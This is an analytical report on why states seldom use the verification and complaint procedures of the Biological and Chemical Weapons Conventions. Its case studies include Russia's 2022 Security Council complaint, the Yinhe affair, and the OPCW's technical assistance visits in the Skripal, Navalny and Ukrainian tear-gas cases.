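Most of these concern things that can have peaceful uses. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to make weapons or to recognise an outbreak, and a list of what is in its freezers would not show which. Russia therefore needed evidence of a weapons purpose to support its accusation.

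The United States and Ukraine answered the allegations point by point. They said American money paid for legitimate work on public health and reducing biological threats, which Article X of the convention encourages. Just before the meeting, they had issued a joint statement with eight other countries, including Iraq, Georgia and Uganda, on how such programmes contribute to health security. American officials pointed out that Russia itself had taken part in such cooperation for nearly two decades. Britain presented its own technical analysis of Russia's material.

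Ninety states attended, fewer than half of those entitled to. The meeting was private, but states published more than 70 working papers, and Lentzos used them to work out where each government stood. Forty-two states rejected the allegations. Eight, including China, Iran and Cuba, supported Russia's use of the procedure and said that questions remained, but only Russia alleged a violation. Twelve backed the convention and its consultation procedure without taking sides, and 25 left no written view. Press reports often gave the split as 35 to 7 against Russia, which Lentzos warns could mislead readers into thinking that seven states had endorsed the accusation.

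The chair's report recorded that members had not reached consensus. Russia could therefore say that its questions were still open, although most governments that expressed a view had rejected its claims.

### The complaint and the vote

Russia lodged its complaint in a letter to the president of the Security Council on 24 October 2022. It argued that the United States and Ukraine had not given the "necessary explanations", according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing from a group that follows the Council's work. Russia attached a dossier of about 310 pages, but it contained the same evidence that Russia had presented in Geneva.

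Some of this evidence came from laboratories in parts of Ukraine that Russian forces had occupied. In The Trench, Zanders notes the irony that Russia obtained it by violating the UN Charter. A UN investigation team would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter territory that Russia held, and would have struggled to establish that anything it found there was authentic.

Russia attached a draft resolution to the letter. It proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). The commission would report by 30 November and then inform the convention's review conference, which members normally hold every five years. The investigators would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, which was not on the Council. The draft did not name a chair or explain how the commission would work.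 From the day of the vote, the commission would have had 28 days to organise itself, investigate and write a report with recommendations.

Russia held two rounds of talks on the draft. Some members suggested that it spell out the commission's mandate and structure, since the first Article VI investigation would set a precedent for later ones. Russia put the text to a vote without changing it. In *Explanation of vote by First Deputy Permanent Representative Dmitry Polyanskiy*, Russia's deputy ambassador accused Western countries of sabotaging the talks. He said they were afraid of a commission and had substituted their own "biased assessments" for a decision by the Council.

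On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for the draft, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. All ten non-permanent members abstained. China said the accused states had not fully answered Russia's questions, so an investigation was a reasonable next step. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said the draft was based on disinformation and bad faith.

The abstaining states gave a variety of reasons:

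| Abstaining state | Main reasons given after the vote |
|---|---|
| Albania | Russia had not substantiated its claims |
| Brazil | The conditions for an investigation had not been met |
| Gabon | Did not speak |
| Ghana | An investigation needs a compelling initial case, and the Geneva meeting had ended without consensus |
| India | Members should settle such matters by consultation, and the convention needs a verification protocol |
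| Ireland | Russia had presented no substantive or credible evidence |
| Kenya | Mistrust could harm peaceful research, and any investigation needs the confidence of all parties |
| Mexico | The evidence was not credible, the deadline was unrealistic, and Russia would be judging its own case |
| Norway | Russia had no evidence, and the draft would set a bad precedent |
| United Arab Emirates | The Council had no broad agreement on when and how to use Article VI |

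Three permanent members voted against Russia's draft, but their votes did not count as vetoes because the draft received only two votes in favor. According to Security Council Report, a permanent member's vote against a draft is a veto only if the draft has the nine votes it needs to pass.

Zanders, by contrast, infers from the Council president's announcement that the vote was procedural. The president said that the draft had failed to obtain "the required number of votes" and did not mention a permanent member's negative vote. If Zanders is right, nine members could order a future investigation over a permanent member's objection. But the announcement is poor evidence that the veto does not apply, because a substantive draft with only two votes in favour would also have failed for lack of votes.

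Applying the duty to abstain would not have changed the result either. If Russia and the United States had both abstained as parties to the dispute, the draft would have had one vote in favour and two against.

### Did the Council filter out a bad complaint?

On one reading, the procedure worked as intended. A complaint under Article VI should include evidence, and the Council's members examined what Russia had supplied and most found it inadequate. Norway's delegate said that her government had studied the documents in detail and believed they strongly suggested that the cooperation between the United States and Ukraine was peaceful.

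In the verbatim record, six of the ten abstaining states said that Russia's evidence was inadequate or that its complaint had not met the conditions for an investigation. With the three states that voted against, that makes nine unpersuaded members out of the Council's fifteen. India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates gave other reasons for abstaining. Gabon gave none, and six days earlier it had called for an independent inquiry. The record therefore does not fully support Lentzos's figure of thirteen unpersuaded members or the Albanian delegate's claim that all ten abstaining states shared the same position.

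The vote also does not show that the procedure can separate well-founded complaints from unfounded ones, since a Council that rejected every complaint would have produced the same result.

Another reading is that the episode made Article VI harder to use in good faith. Zanders concludes from the members' explanations that they now expect a state to bring substantial new evidence if it has already tried a consultative meeting. He would like members to make this a rule, barring complaints based on material that an earlier meeting found inconclusive or insufficient. Such a rule would have stopped Russia, but it could also stop an honest complainant, because Article V gives a state no power to collect evidence. If the accused government revealed nothing at the consultative meeting, its accuser would have no new evidence to take to the Council.

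Whether a government could meet such a standard would depend on how strictly members applied it. Ghana asked for a "compelling prima facie case", meaning one strong enough on its face to require an answer, and Norway wanted "probable cause". Both standards require much less than proof. A government with good intelligence might meet them if it were willing to reveal what it knew.

Unlike most potential complainants, Russia had a seat on the Council, which it used to submit its own resolution along with its complaint and so propose the terms of the investigation itself. Norway called this "deeply problematic". Zanders thinks members may now have to decide whether a permanent member should be allowed to do this. Lentzos worries more about repetition, since nothing prevents Russia from requesting more meetings and filing more complaints that waste members' time.

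Several members said they were trying to protect the procedure for later use. Norway abstained to "safeguard the integrity of future good-faith requests". Ireland upheld every member's right to complain, and Mexico said the lack of a precedent was no reason to dismiss a request. If Russia's draft had passed, it might have become the model for later investigations, in which every Council member, including any accused member, would sit on the commission. Zanders points out that this would have given China a role in any investigation of itself.

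The Council was right to reject the complaint, given the evidence and the draft it had. It is harder to tell whether its decision will discourage honest complaints. States had left Article VI unused for 47 years before Russia's complaint, so a few more years without a complaint would prove little. The veto, the lack of procedures and the political repercussions of accusing another state all predate 2022 and are enough to explain why other governments have not filed complaints.

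### The Secretary-General's mechanism

A state that suspects a biological attack can also go to the UN Secretary-General, who may investigate the alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The General Assembly asked him to take this role in 1987. He acts on reports from member states and does not need the Security Council's approval to send a team. In 2013 he sent inspectors to Syria, who confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. Norway told the Council in 2022 that Russia's conduct showed why this mechanism must stay independent and free from the veto.

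Even when an investigation avoids the veto, investigators still need permission to enter a country. Zanders notes that in March 1988 UN investigators could not travel to Halabja, a town in northern Iraq that Iraqi forces had attacked with chemical weapons, even though Iran controlled much of the surrounding region.

The mechanism covers only alleged use, so it would have helped little with most of Russia's claims, which concerned laboratory research. A state that suspects a secret programme like the Soviet one likewise has only Articles V and VI to use.

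### The failed protocol and the current talks

Governments once came close to creating a third option, a protocol that would have given the Biological Weapons Convention its own verification system. A group of members began negotiating it in the mid-1990s. The 2001 draft would have required members to declare their biodefence facilities every year and accept visits to randomly chosen sites. If one member accused another of a violation, an independent body would have investigated instead of the Security Council, so a veto could not have blocked the investigation.

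The United States took part in the talks but rejected the draft in 2001. Early that year, negotiators also still disagreed widely over several parts of the text, including export controls and how far site visits should go, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members have held no negotiations on a binding protocol since.

Russia's complaint gave supporters of a protocol a new argument. India abstained, and its Permanent Mission to the UN called for a binding and non-discriminatory verification system in *UNSC resolution invoking Article VI of the BWC* (2022). Brazil said that the dispute reinforced the need for such a system. China, which had voted with Russia, also wanted talks on a protocol to resume. Although these governments disagreed about Russia's complaint, they all thought the convention needed a better way to handle complaints. The final document of the review conference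 that December did not mention Russia's allegations.

Members have since returned to the subject in a working group on strengthening the convention. The group is supposed to make recommendations in seven areas, including compliance and verification, to the next review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group's seventh session ended in December 2025 without a final report. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, scheduled another session for February 2026. At that session, he limited delegates to three minutes for their first comment on any paragraph and two minutes for a second, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026).

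When the group met again in August 2026, it had already spent 50 working days on matters of substance, by CBW Events' count (2026). Delegates made progress on a proposed body to review developments in science and technology but remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and equipment, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Export controls had also divided the negotiators of the failed protocol 25 years earlier. The August session ended with another procedural report, and a seventh revision of the draft final report went out the following week (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

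One proposal before the group directly concerns Article VI. In a working paper, Kazakhstan (2024) suggested an international agency that would, among other things, help members cooperate with an investigation ordered by the Security Council. The agency could provide some of the organisation that was missing in 2022. But it would start work on a complaint only after the Council had voted to investigate, so a permanent member could still block the investigation.

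The working group has five days of negotiation left before it must report. Its tenth session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page for the talks, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

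## What it costs a state to accuse another

States hardly ever take biological weapons complaints to the Security Council, largely because of the veto. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no veto, and a request for a challenge inspection is very hard to block. If governments that suspect violations still don't request one, either the drawbacks of asking are too great or they are less sure than they sound.

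### Accusations without a request

Governments accuse one another of chemical weapons violations fairly freely. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, another member of the convention, of breaking it. Iran denied this, and Washington never requested a challenge inspection, as Tucker notes in his account of the workshop on the imaginary state of Erehwon. In January 2002 John Bolton, then US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that a challenge inspection might sometimes be the best way to resolve a suspicion. He complained that some members wrongly treated such inspections as an abuse of political power.

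The American accusations became more specific at the convention's first review conference in 2003, which Asada describes in his chapter of Thakur and Haru. Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States believed that Iran already had stocks of blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. He also named Sudan as a country of concern, 22 years before the United States formally determined that Sudan had used chemical weapons. The United States did not request an inspection of either country.

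Cuba likewise accused the United States of violating the convention at the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but it did not use its right to demand an inspection there.

A state risks little by accusing another in a speech, because nobody checks the claim. If it requests an inspection instead, inspectors go to a particular place to test the claim, and every member of the convention eventually receives their report. Most of the drawbacks of accusing another state come from this difference.

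### Exposing intelligence sources

A requesting state does not have to name its sources, but the details of its suspicion can reveal them. If the request in the Erehwon scenario had mentioned the factory managers' argument about ingredients, Erehwon could have worked out whose telephone the Americans were listening to.

Information in the request is also likely to leak because so many people receive it. The Executive Council is supposed to be a secure setting, but Tucker reports that delegates generally pass on what they hear to their governments. The Council in the scenario included Iran, Cuba and Sudan. The workshop's participants therefore expected a requesting state to rely as far as it could on press reports and other public material.

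Many governments would regard a challenge inspection without prior private consultation as a "slap in the face", according to the workshop's participants. But a government that asks for clarification first reveals what it suspects, and the accused state may use the time to remove the evidence.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) examines the same problem in nuclear inspections. It argues that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. It also argues that international organisations, which scholars usually value for making information public, can also help by keeping it secret, because states will share more with a body that can analyse sensitive material and act on it without publishing it.

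Sharing intelligence also endangers inspectorates, not only national agencies, although effective verification depends on it, writes Acton (2014) in *International Verification and Intelligence*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, came to rely more on outside information after the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from its inspectors. After a graph was leaked to the Associated Press, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2012) warned that the agency's credibility would suffer badly unless it vetted such material rigorously and handled it carefully.

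By this standard, the procedure for challenge inspections is poorly designed. An accuser has to present its request to 41 governments, some of which may be friendly with the accused, and cannot just give its evidence to the OPCW's professional staff and let them decide whether to inspect.

### When inspectors find nothing

In 1993 the United States publicly alleged that a Chinese ship was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons, but a search with US representatives present found none. This was not a challenge inspection, because the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force and the search took place by agreement. It still illustrates how a search that finds nothing can harm the accuser.

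The ship was the Yinhe, a container vessel that left China in July. American intelligence indicated that it was taking to Iran two chemicals used to make poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride. John Tkacik, the State Department's chief China analyst at the time, recalled in a 2001 interview, extracted in *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018), that officials thought the intelligence was "solid gold". The CIA feared that China would get rid of the evidence if Washington raised the matter, so American diplomats first asked in general terms whether Chinese law allowed the export of such a chemical. China replied that it did not. The US ambassador made the specific accusation only after the ship had left Chinese ports.

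China denied that the chemicals were on board. In early August it made the dispute public and accused the United States of bullying. American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe around the Persian Gulf while diplomats looked for a country that would let it dock. Saudi officials eventually led a search at the port of Dammam, with Chinese and American delegations present. Tkacik remembered about 23 people from the CIA being there. They went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, the State Department admitted that a search of the ship's 600 containers turned up neither chemical.

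The next day China demanded a formal apology and $13 million in damages, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, told the newspaper he worried that the episode would make everyone "super-cautious". A senior official, speaking anonymously, disagreed and said it did not matter whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because other countries would notice that the United States was prepared to act.

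Some American officials still believed the original intelligence and thought the crew had unloaded the chemicals or thrown them overboard. The Stanford University News Service reported a different account from Hua, a former engineer in China's missile programme. He said that the chemicals had been on the original loading list, but that Chinese customs stopped the export after China intercepted an American agent's report to Washington. Hua relied on unnamed sources in China, so this is weak evidence. If he was right, the Americans had correctly identified a planned shipment but accused China after customs had stopped it.

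A challenge inspection that found nothing could do similar damage if the public took it as proof of innocence. Asada notes that inspectors may miss a hidden chemical weapons programme, particularly if they don't know which site to visit. The accuser would also find it harder to justify sanctions or other measures of its own. Asada suggests that, for Washington, leaving a country under suspicion may be better than having inspectors appear to clear it.

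### Retaliation

A government that demands an inspection may soon have to accept one, because the accused state will probably be hostile and may feel entitled to demand an inspection in return if inspectors find nothing. The convention sets no limit on the number of requests a member can make.

Iran gave a mild example of this at the 2003 review conference. After Rademaker's speech, it used its right of reply to deny the charges and to accuse the United States of also violating the convention. One of its complaints was about the 1998 US law implementing the convention.

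That law, as it stands in the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse entry to inspectors it authorises. It has a broad exception for the president, who can deny an inspection simply by determining that it "may pose a threat" to national security interests, according to the wording Asada quotes.

A retaliatory request could therefore force the president to choose between admitting foreign inspectors to a secret site and breaking the treaty that his government had just accused another country of breaking. Asada points out that the law does not itself violate the convention, because the violation would occur only if a president used it.

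Managed access reduces this burden, but preparing a sensitive site takes effort, and some risk to secrets remains. The risk is greatest for countries with many secret military sites. These countries tend to have large intelligence services, so the governments best able to detect a violation may also have the most to fear from retaliation.

### Damage to other business

States that suspect each other of cheating usually have other matters to discuss, and an accusation can disrupt those discussions. In the Erehwon scenario, the United States had cut off relations with Erehwon after a revolution, but both countries had recently elected new presidents and were making tentative diplomatic overtures. A challenge inspection would have put the overtures at risk. Asada suggests that concern about wider relations may also have kept the United States from requesting inspections in real disputes.

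The Yinhe affair harmed American diplomacy on other subjects. The United States was also pressing China at the time about missile exports, nuclear sales to Pakistan and weapons sales to Iran. According to Tkacik in van Heijst, Chinese officials afterwards cited the Yinhe whenever the Americans claimed to have intelligence about such matters. A later Wisconsin Project article, *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*, suggested that the United States might now hesitate to confront China without conclusive evidence. James Lilley, a former ambassador to China, told the Wisconsin Project that the Americans "fell right into their trap". A failed accusation can thus make later ones harder to pursue, even if they are better founded.

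### One state pays and every member benefits

If a challenge inspection exposes a violator, all the other members of the convention are safer. But only the requesting state risks its intelligence sources, its reputation and its relations with the accused. Each member therefore has a reason to wait for another to act.

Participants in the 2002 workshop agreed that one or two challenge inspections a year would be good for the convention, but thought it would be hard to find a case serious enough to justify an inspection that would also do little political harm to the requesting state. Governments can share some of the political burden by acting together, as five European states did when they sent Russia a joint clarification request in March 2026.

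The other members may also resent an inspection because it uses up shared resources. In 2002 the OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections. In the workshop's scenario, sending 30 inspectors to Erehwon meant cutting that year's routine inspections of chemical plants. Participants thought governments should not base the decision on money and suggested a contingency fund.

Publicity may also harm the treaty. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, describes two ways this can happen. A state that learns many others are cheating may conclude that it would suffer little disgrace for cheating too. Or it may learn that a rival is arming and break the rules to defend itself.

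The formal model has three states. One, the enforcer, can see whether a second state has broken the rules and knows how severely it can punish the violator. It then decides whether to reveal the violation. The third state learns of the violation only if the enforcer reveals it, and then decides whether to break the rules as well. Publicity is useful if the enforcer can force the violator to stop, but otherwise it may only lead the third state to break the rules too.

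Carnegie and Carson tested the model against declassified American documents on other countries' nuclear programmes. They found that US leaders concealed violations when they thought a programme was irreversible and likely to prompt others to follow, and otherwise shared what they knew. Carnegie and Carson warn that frequent concealment can itself undermine confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules.

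This argument does not fit the disputes over Iran and Sudan well, because the United States made its accusations in public. A government worried about publicity would have kept quiet. The argument may be more useful for explaining suspicions that governments have never made public.

### Each year without a request raises the stakes

By 2002 the OPCW had carried out hundreds of routine inspections and no challenge inspections. The workshop's participants thought this gap had grown so wide that nobody could still describe a challenge inspection as a normal part of the convention. They also saw a growing, unrealistic expectation that the first one should expose a clear violation.

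The longer states go without requesting a challenge inspection, the bigger an event the first request becomes. The requesting state then needs stronger evidence and faces more embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, so it is more likely to wait. The first inspection would also attract many journalists, and the accused state would largely control what they saw. Tucker adds that the inspection would set a precedent for every later challenge inspection and perhaps for other treaties.

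Participants were describing the effect of five years without a request for a challenge inspection. By late 2026 the convention had been in force for more than 29 years, still without one. If they were right, the first request would now be a much bigger event than it would have been in 2002, though this can't be checked until a state makes one.

Governments have disagreed about how to change this pattern. Britain wanted challenge inspections to become more routine. India objected that entering another country's house should not be a "casual, routine, repetitive activity". In 2000 South Africa proposed a purely technical kind of inspection that would clear up uncertainties without the political meaning of a challenge.

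Asada suggests that a state could request a challenge inspection in a friendly country to clear up a technical question about compliance. This would give inspectors and governments a first case without a serious quarrel. He admits that some members might consider such a request irregular. The workshop's participants also discussed using a request to test the procedure, but warned that a request without a real foundation could do as much harm as having no inspections at all.

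### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these costs can keep a government from accusing another state even when it is fairly sure it is right.

Suppose the accuser is 80% sure that another state has chemical weapons. If the weapons exist, inspectors have a 30% chance of finding evidence. Finding evidence is worth 100 points to the accuser, and finding none is worth −40. Exposed sources and retaliation subtract 20 points whatever the inspectors find.

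The chance of success is 80% of 30%, or 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of a null result. The expected value of a request is therefore:

(0.24 × 100) − (0.76 × 40) − 20 = 24 − 30.4 − 20 = −26.4

If silence has a payoff of zero, the accuser does better by staying silent. A request would break even if its overall chance of success were about 43%. To reach that, inspectors would have to detect a real violation about 54% of the time, since the accuser is only 80% sure that a violation exists.

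| Change to the example | Expected value of a request |
|---|---|
| None | −26.4 |
| Accuser is certain of the violation | −18 |
| Exposure and retaliation cost nothing | −6.4 |
| Null result costs nothing | +4 |
| Inspectors detect 54% of real violations | About 0 |

In this example, even an accuser that was certain the weapons existed would expect to lose more than it gained by requesting an inspection, because inspectors would still miss them 70% of the time. Better intelligence about where the weapons are would help more than better intelligence about whether they exist, since it would raise the inspectors' chance of finding them. The request would also be worthwhile if a null result did the accuser no harm. The workshop's participants recommended something similar when they advised a requesting state to say from the start that it wanted to clarify a concern, not to catch a violator.

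The public would be wrong to treat the null result as proof of innocence. In 100 such cases, the accused state would have weapons in 80, and inspectors would find evidence in 24 of those and miss the weapons in the other 56. The state would be innocent in the remaining 20 cases and, assuming no false alarms, inspectors would find nothing. The state would therefore be guilty in 56 of the 76 cases with a null result, so the null result should lower the accuser's confidence only from 80% to about 74%.

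The example also shows how an inspection can be worthwhile for the members as a whole but not for the state that has to request it, because nobody compensates that state for its loss. The accuser would break even if success were worth 210 to it instead of 100. If exposing the violator were worth more than 110 to all the other members combined, they would gain more than the accuser lost, leaving aside any losses of their own.

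The calculation leaves out the harm from doing nothing, which could be very great if the accused state were preparing to use its weapons. It also counts every inspection that finds no evidence as equally bad for the accuser, although a state that obstructs inspectors may look more suspicious.

### Why a violator might refuse entry

A guilty state can try to hide the evidence or keep inspectors away from it. The workshop's participants expected a violator with filled munitions to keep inspectors out, since being caught would harm it more than obstructing the inspection.

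An accused state that refuses an inspection can claim that it is protecting military secrets, commercial information or the rights of a private owner. Its allies on the Executive Council can accept that explanation or pretend to. They would find it much harder to defend the state if inspectors had photographed a stack of nerve-agent shells.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the harm to the violator would be 100 if it were caught and 40 if it refused entry. If inspectors had a 30% chance of finding proof, the average harm from letting them in would be 30. The violator would do better to admit them and rely on concealment, especially as it could have about five days to prepare. At a 54% chance, the average harm would be 54, so the violator would refuse.

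Better inspectors might therefore lead to more refusals rather than more proof. If other governments regarded a refusal as an admission of guilt, the accuser would gain almost as much as it would from finding the weapons. But it would gain little if they saw the refusal as an ordinary security precaution, and it would still face the consequences of having asked.

An innocent state may have reasons to keep inspectors out, so refusal is not conclusive evidence of guilt. This is harder for the United States to dispute because its own law lets the president turn inspectors away on security grounds, and a country that did the same could point to that law.

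Partial refusals are even more ambiguous, but they can still help the accuser. In the worked example, inspectors miss the weapons in 56 of 100 cases. If half of those violators avoided detection only by obstructing the inspectors, and the accuser lost nothing in those cases, the expected value of a request would rise from −26.4 to −15.2, so the accuser would still expect to lose.

### Other explanations for the lack of requests

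The evidence that these consequences deter states from using the procedures is mostly expert judgement. The workshop's participants included officials from the US State and Defense Departments, which would have a say in any American request, so their views deserve some weight. But they were discussing an imaginary case, and Asada was inferring motives from public behaviour. States may have other reasons for rarely or never using the procedures.

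States may have had few serious violations to report. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, takes this view in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, writing that the absence of inspection requests in the convention's first 16 years reflected confidence and trust between its members. *Chemical Weapons Challenges Ahead* (van Ham, van der Meer and Ellahi, 2017) gives some support to the idea that violations are uncommon, reporting that most military establishments see little practical use for chemical weapons.

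Mutual trust is a poor explanation for why there have been few requests, since the United States told a full conference that it believed Iran had chemical weapons. Nobody inspected the suspected sites, so that belief may have been wrong. The rarity of violations could also explain why requests are few, but not why a government that claimed to know of a violation made none.

Weak evidence is a more plausible reason not to request an inspection. A government may know enough to say that it "believes" another state has nerve agent without knowing which building to search. Weak evidence may also explain why Cuba made no request. Cuba and the United States were already hostile, so Cuba had little goodwill to lose, and an American refusal to open Guantánamo would have embarrassed Washington. However, Cuba may also have feared an American request in return.

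Weak evidence does not always stop a government from making a formal accusation, as Russia showed with its complaint to the Security Council in 2022. It matters mainly because it makes an inspection more likely to find nothing, which harms the accuser. Without that harm, a government with a reasonable suspicion could request an inspection simply to find out whether it was right. Weak evidence and the fear of finding nothing are therefore largely parts of the same explanation for why states rarely use these procedures.

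Governments may also have had better tools. This explanation is convincing for some recent cases, in which states attacked on their own soil could invite the OPCW to examine the poison. It is less convincing for the early years, because most such OPCW operations came long after the American accusations against Iran in 2002 and 2003. According to Gade, the OPCW had received no clarification requests by 2013 either. Governments may have questioned one another in private, but for 16 years they avoided even the mildest formal step that the OPCW would have had to report to all its members.

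## What governments do instead of demanding an inspection

In October 2026 Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was the gravest threat to the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, it said Russia had used Novichok nerve agents on British streets in 2018 and against Alexei Navalny in 2020, had very probably poisoned Navalny with a different toxin in 2024, and was systematically using tear gas and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Britain did not ask for an inspection in Russia. A month later, in the UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, it repeated the charges and asked members to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for the attacks in Ukraine.

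Governments with suspicions like these can take several measures short of a challenge inspection. What they can learn from each one depends largely on who may start it and whose consent it needs.

| Tool | Who starts it | Whose consent it needs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification request | Any member | Nobody's, but the accused state writes the answer | The accused state's official account | Whether the account is true |
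| Technical assistance visit | The state that wants the visit | That state's | Which chemical was present and whether the evidence is authentic | Who used the chemical and who made it |
| Investigation by the attacked state | That state | Nobody else's | The course of an attack and possible suspects | Whether outsiders should accept the accuser's conclusion |
| Investigation by the accused state | That state | Its own | Whatever it is willing to look for and disclose | Anything it would rather hide |
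| Sanctions | Any government | Nobody else's | Nothing new | Whether the evidence is sound, if it stays secret |
| Keeping a state off the Executive Council | The members, in an election | Enough members' votes | How much support the state has | Whether the state broke the rules |
| Challenge inspection | Any member | Nobody's, unless 31 Council members block it | What is at a particular site | Who carried out an attack somewhere else |

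### Salisbury and Navalny

Technical assistance visits are based on Article VIII of the convention, which lets members ask the Secretariat for technical help, including the evaluation of chemicals. Britain used this provision in 2018 after the attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. A few months later Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died after exposure to the same type of nerve agent in nearby Amesbury. Britain asked for help there too, and later asked for that help to be extended.

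The visits gave Britain laboratory results from people outside the British government. This mattered because Russia denied involvement, and other countries had no reason to trust either side's word.

Germany could make a similar request in 2020 only because Navalny, who fell ill in Russia, was flown to Berlin for treatment. Germany could then invite the OPCW to take samples from him. If he had stayed in a Russian hospital, the invitation would have had to come from Russia. An accused state can also ask for help. The OPCW's *Technical Assistance Visit* page includes a response to a Russian request about the allegations over Navalny.

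Navalny died in Russian custody in 2024, where no other government could invite inspectors. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom later concluded that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a highly toxic substance, and that Russia had the means and opportunity to do it. The *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026), from Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, set out these conclusions and supported the five governments' efforts to seek clarification under the convention. Means and opportunity do not prove that Russia poisoned him, although few people outside the Russian state could have reached him in custody.

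The same five governments sent Russia the joint clarification request of March 2026. France's follow-up letter in May suggests that Russia's answer had not satisfied the French government. The other members can't check such an answer without access to people, records or places in the accused state.

A record of late or evasive replies may still help the accuser by showing that it tried to settle the matter through talks, which would make a later request for a challenge inspection harder to dismiss as abusive. So far, though, governments have used clarification requests as an alternative to an inspection rather than as preparation for one.

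The members have also been improving the OPCW's ability to analyse samples. In autumn 2026 the Executive Council unanimously backed a decision to strengthen the OPCW's analysis of biotoxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Britain said that a network of biotoxin laboratories would help the OPCW identify these poisons quickly. The network would be valuable in another case like Navalny's if somebody could get a sample out of the country.

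### Tear gas in Ukraine

The best-documented use of these tools is in Ukraine. Ukraine accuses Russia of using tear gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and dugouts into the open, where drones and artillery can kill them. The convention lets police use tear gas and other riot control agents but bans their use as a method of warfare.

In May 2024 the OPCW said that Russia and Ukraine had accused each other of using chemical weapons, and that the information from both sides was "insufficiently substantiated". The same month, the United States formally determined that Russia had used riot control agents and the choking agent chloropicrin, according to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank. The American government could rely on its own intelligence, while the OPCW had no samples it could vouch for.

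Ukraine then invited the OPCW to visit. After Ukraine signed an agreement on the legal privileges and immunities of the organisation's staff, a team came for two days in July 2024 (Rozei, 2024, *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations*). The team delivered 70 gas detectors and trained 20 emergency workers to use them.

The first confirmed sample came from a trench near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. On 20 September 2024 Ukrainian border guards heard a drone approach and then something hit the ground. A soldier who went to look about ten minutes later found a silver grenade and smelled something pungent. His eyes watered for about five minutes and his nose stayed blocked for about 20. The guards left the grenade in place, and Ukrainian investigators filmed themselves collecting it two days later.

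During a three-day visit, an OPCW team received three samples from Ukraine rather than collecting them itself: the grenade, soil from a dark patch beside it, and soil from ten metres away for comparison (OPCW, 2024). The team interviewed four people in private, checked the time and location data in the photographs and videos, and looked at messages about the grenade on the witnesses' phones. This allowed it to confirm that the samples came from the trench and that the Ukrainians had handled them properly.

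Two laboratories then separately found CS, a common tear gas, in both the grenade and the dark soil. One also found a trace in the comparison sample. The team recorded the Cyrillic markings on the grenade and the witnesses' statement that "opposing troops" were about eight kilometres away, but did not say who had dropped the grenade.

In February 2025, the OPCW (2025) reported on three more incidents, all from October 2024. Its *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), which followed in June, covered an incident on 28 February near the village of Mariivka, where the evidence came closer to identifying the attacker. A Ukrainian observer had intercepted the video from an approaching drone and recognised the power lines over the Dnieper, the river between his post and the Russian-held nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia. His commander shot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away. The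 laboratories found CS in the two grenades recovered with the wreckage, and at very low levels on the drone's frame. The report still did not attribute the attack to anyone, because Ukraine had asked only for an evaluation of its samples and evidence.

These three reports cover five incidents. Ukraine's own count is far higher. It rose from 9,905 cases in July 2025 to more than 12,500 in March 2026 and more than 14,000 in November 2026. No outsider has checked most of them. Even Ukraine's prosecutors had verified only 72 of more than 6,000 reported cases, about 1%, according to a document attached to *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, 2025).

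The unconfirmed reports may still be true. Specialists may have to walk for kilometres under fire to reach a position, and soldiers who have just been gassed have more urgent things to do than save grenade fragments, as The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* explains. Ukraine also lacked hundreds of advanced detectors, which cost $100,000 to $600,000 each. In one month in autumn 2024, its forces could identify the chemical in only 15 of 323 recorded cases. The confirmed incidents make it credible that such attacks happen, but they are too few and too concentrated in one region to support an estimate of the total.

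### From the chemical to the culprit

On 7 July 2025 Ukraine asked the Director-General to take steps towards an independent body to investigate the alleged attacks. The body would collect further evidence and identify the "perpetrators, organisers, sponsors", according to the request, which Reuters saw and RNZ (2025) quoted. Ukraine cited a June 2018 decision by the conference of all members, which affirmed that those responsible for any chemical attack on a member's territory should be identified. Ukraine did not request a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, the convention's existing procedures.

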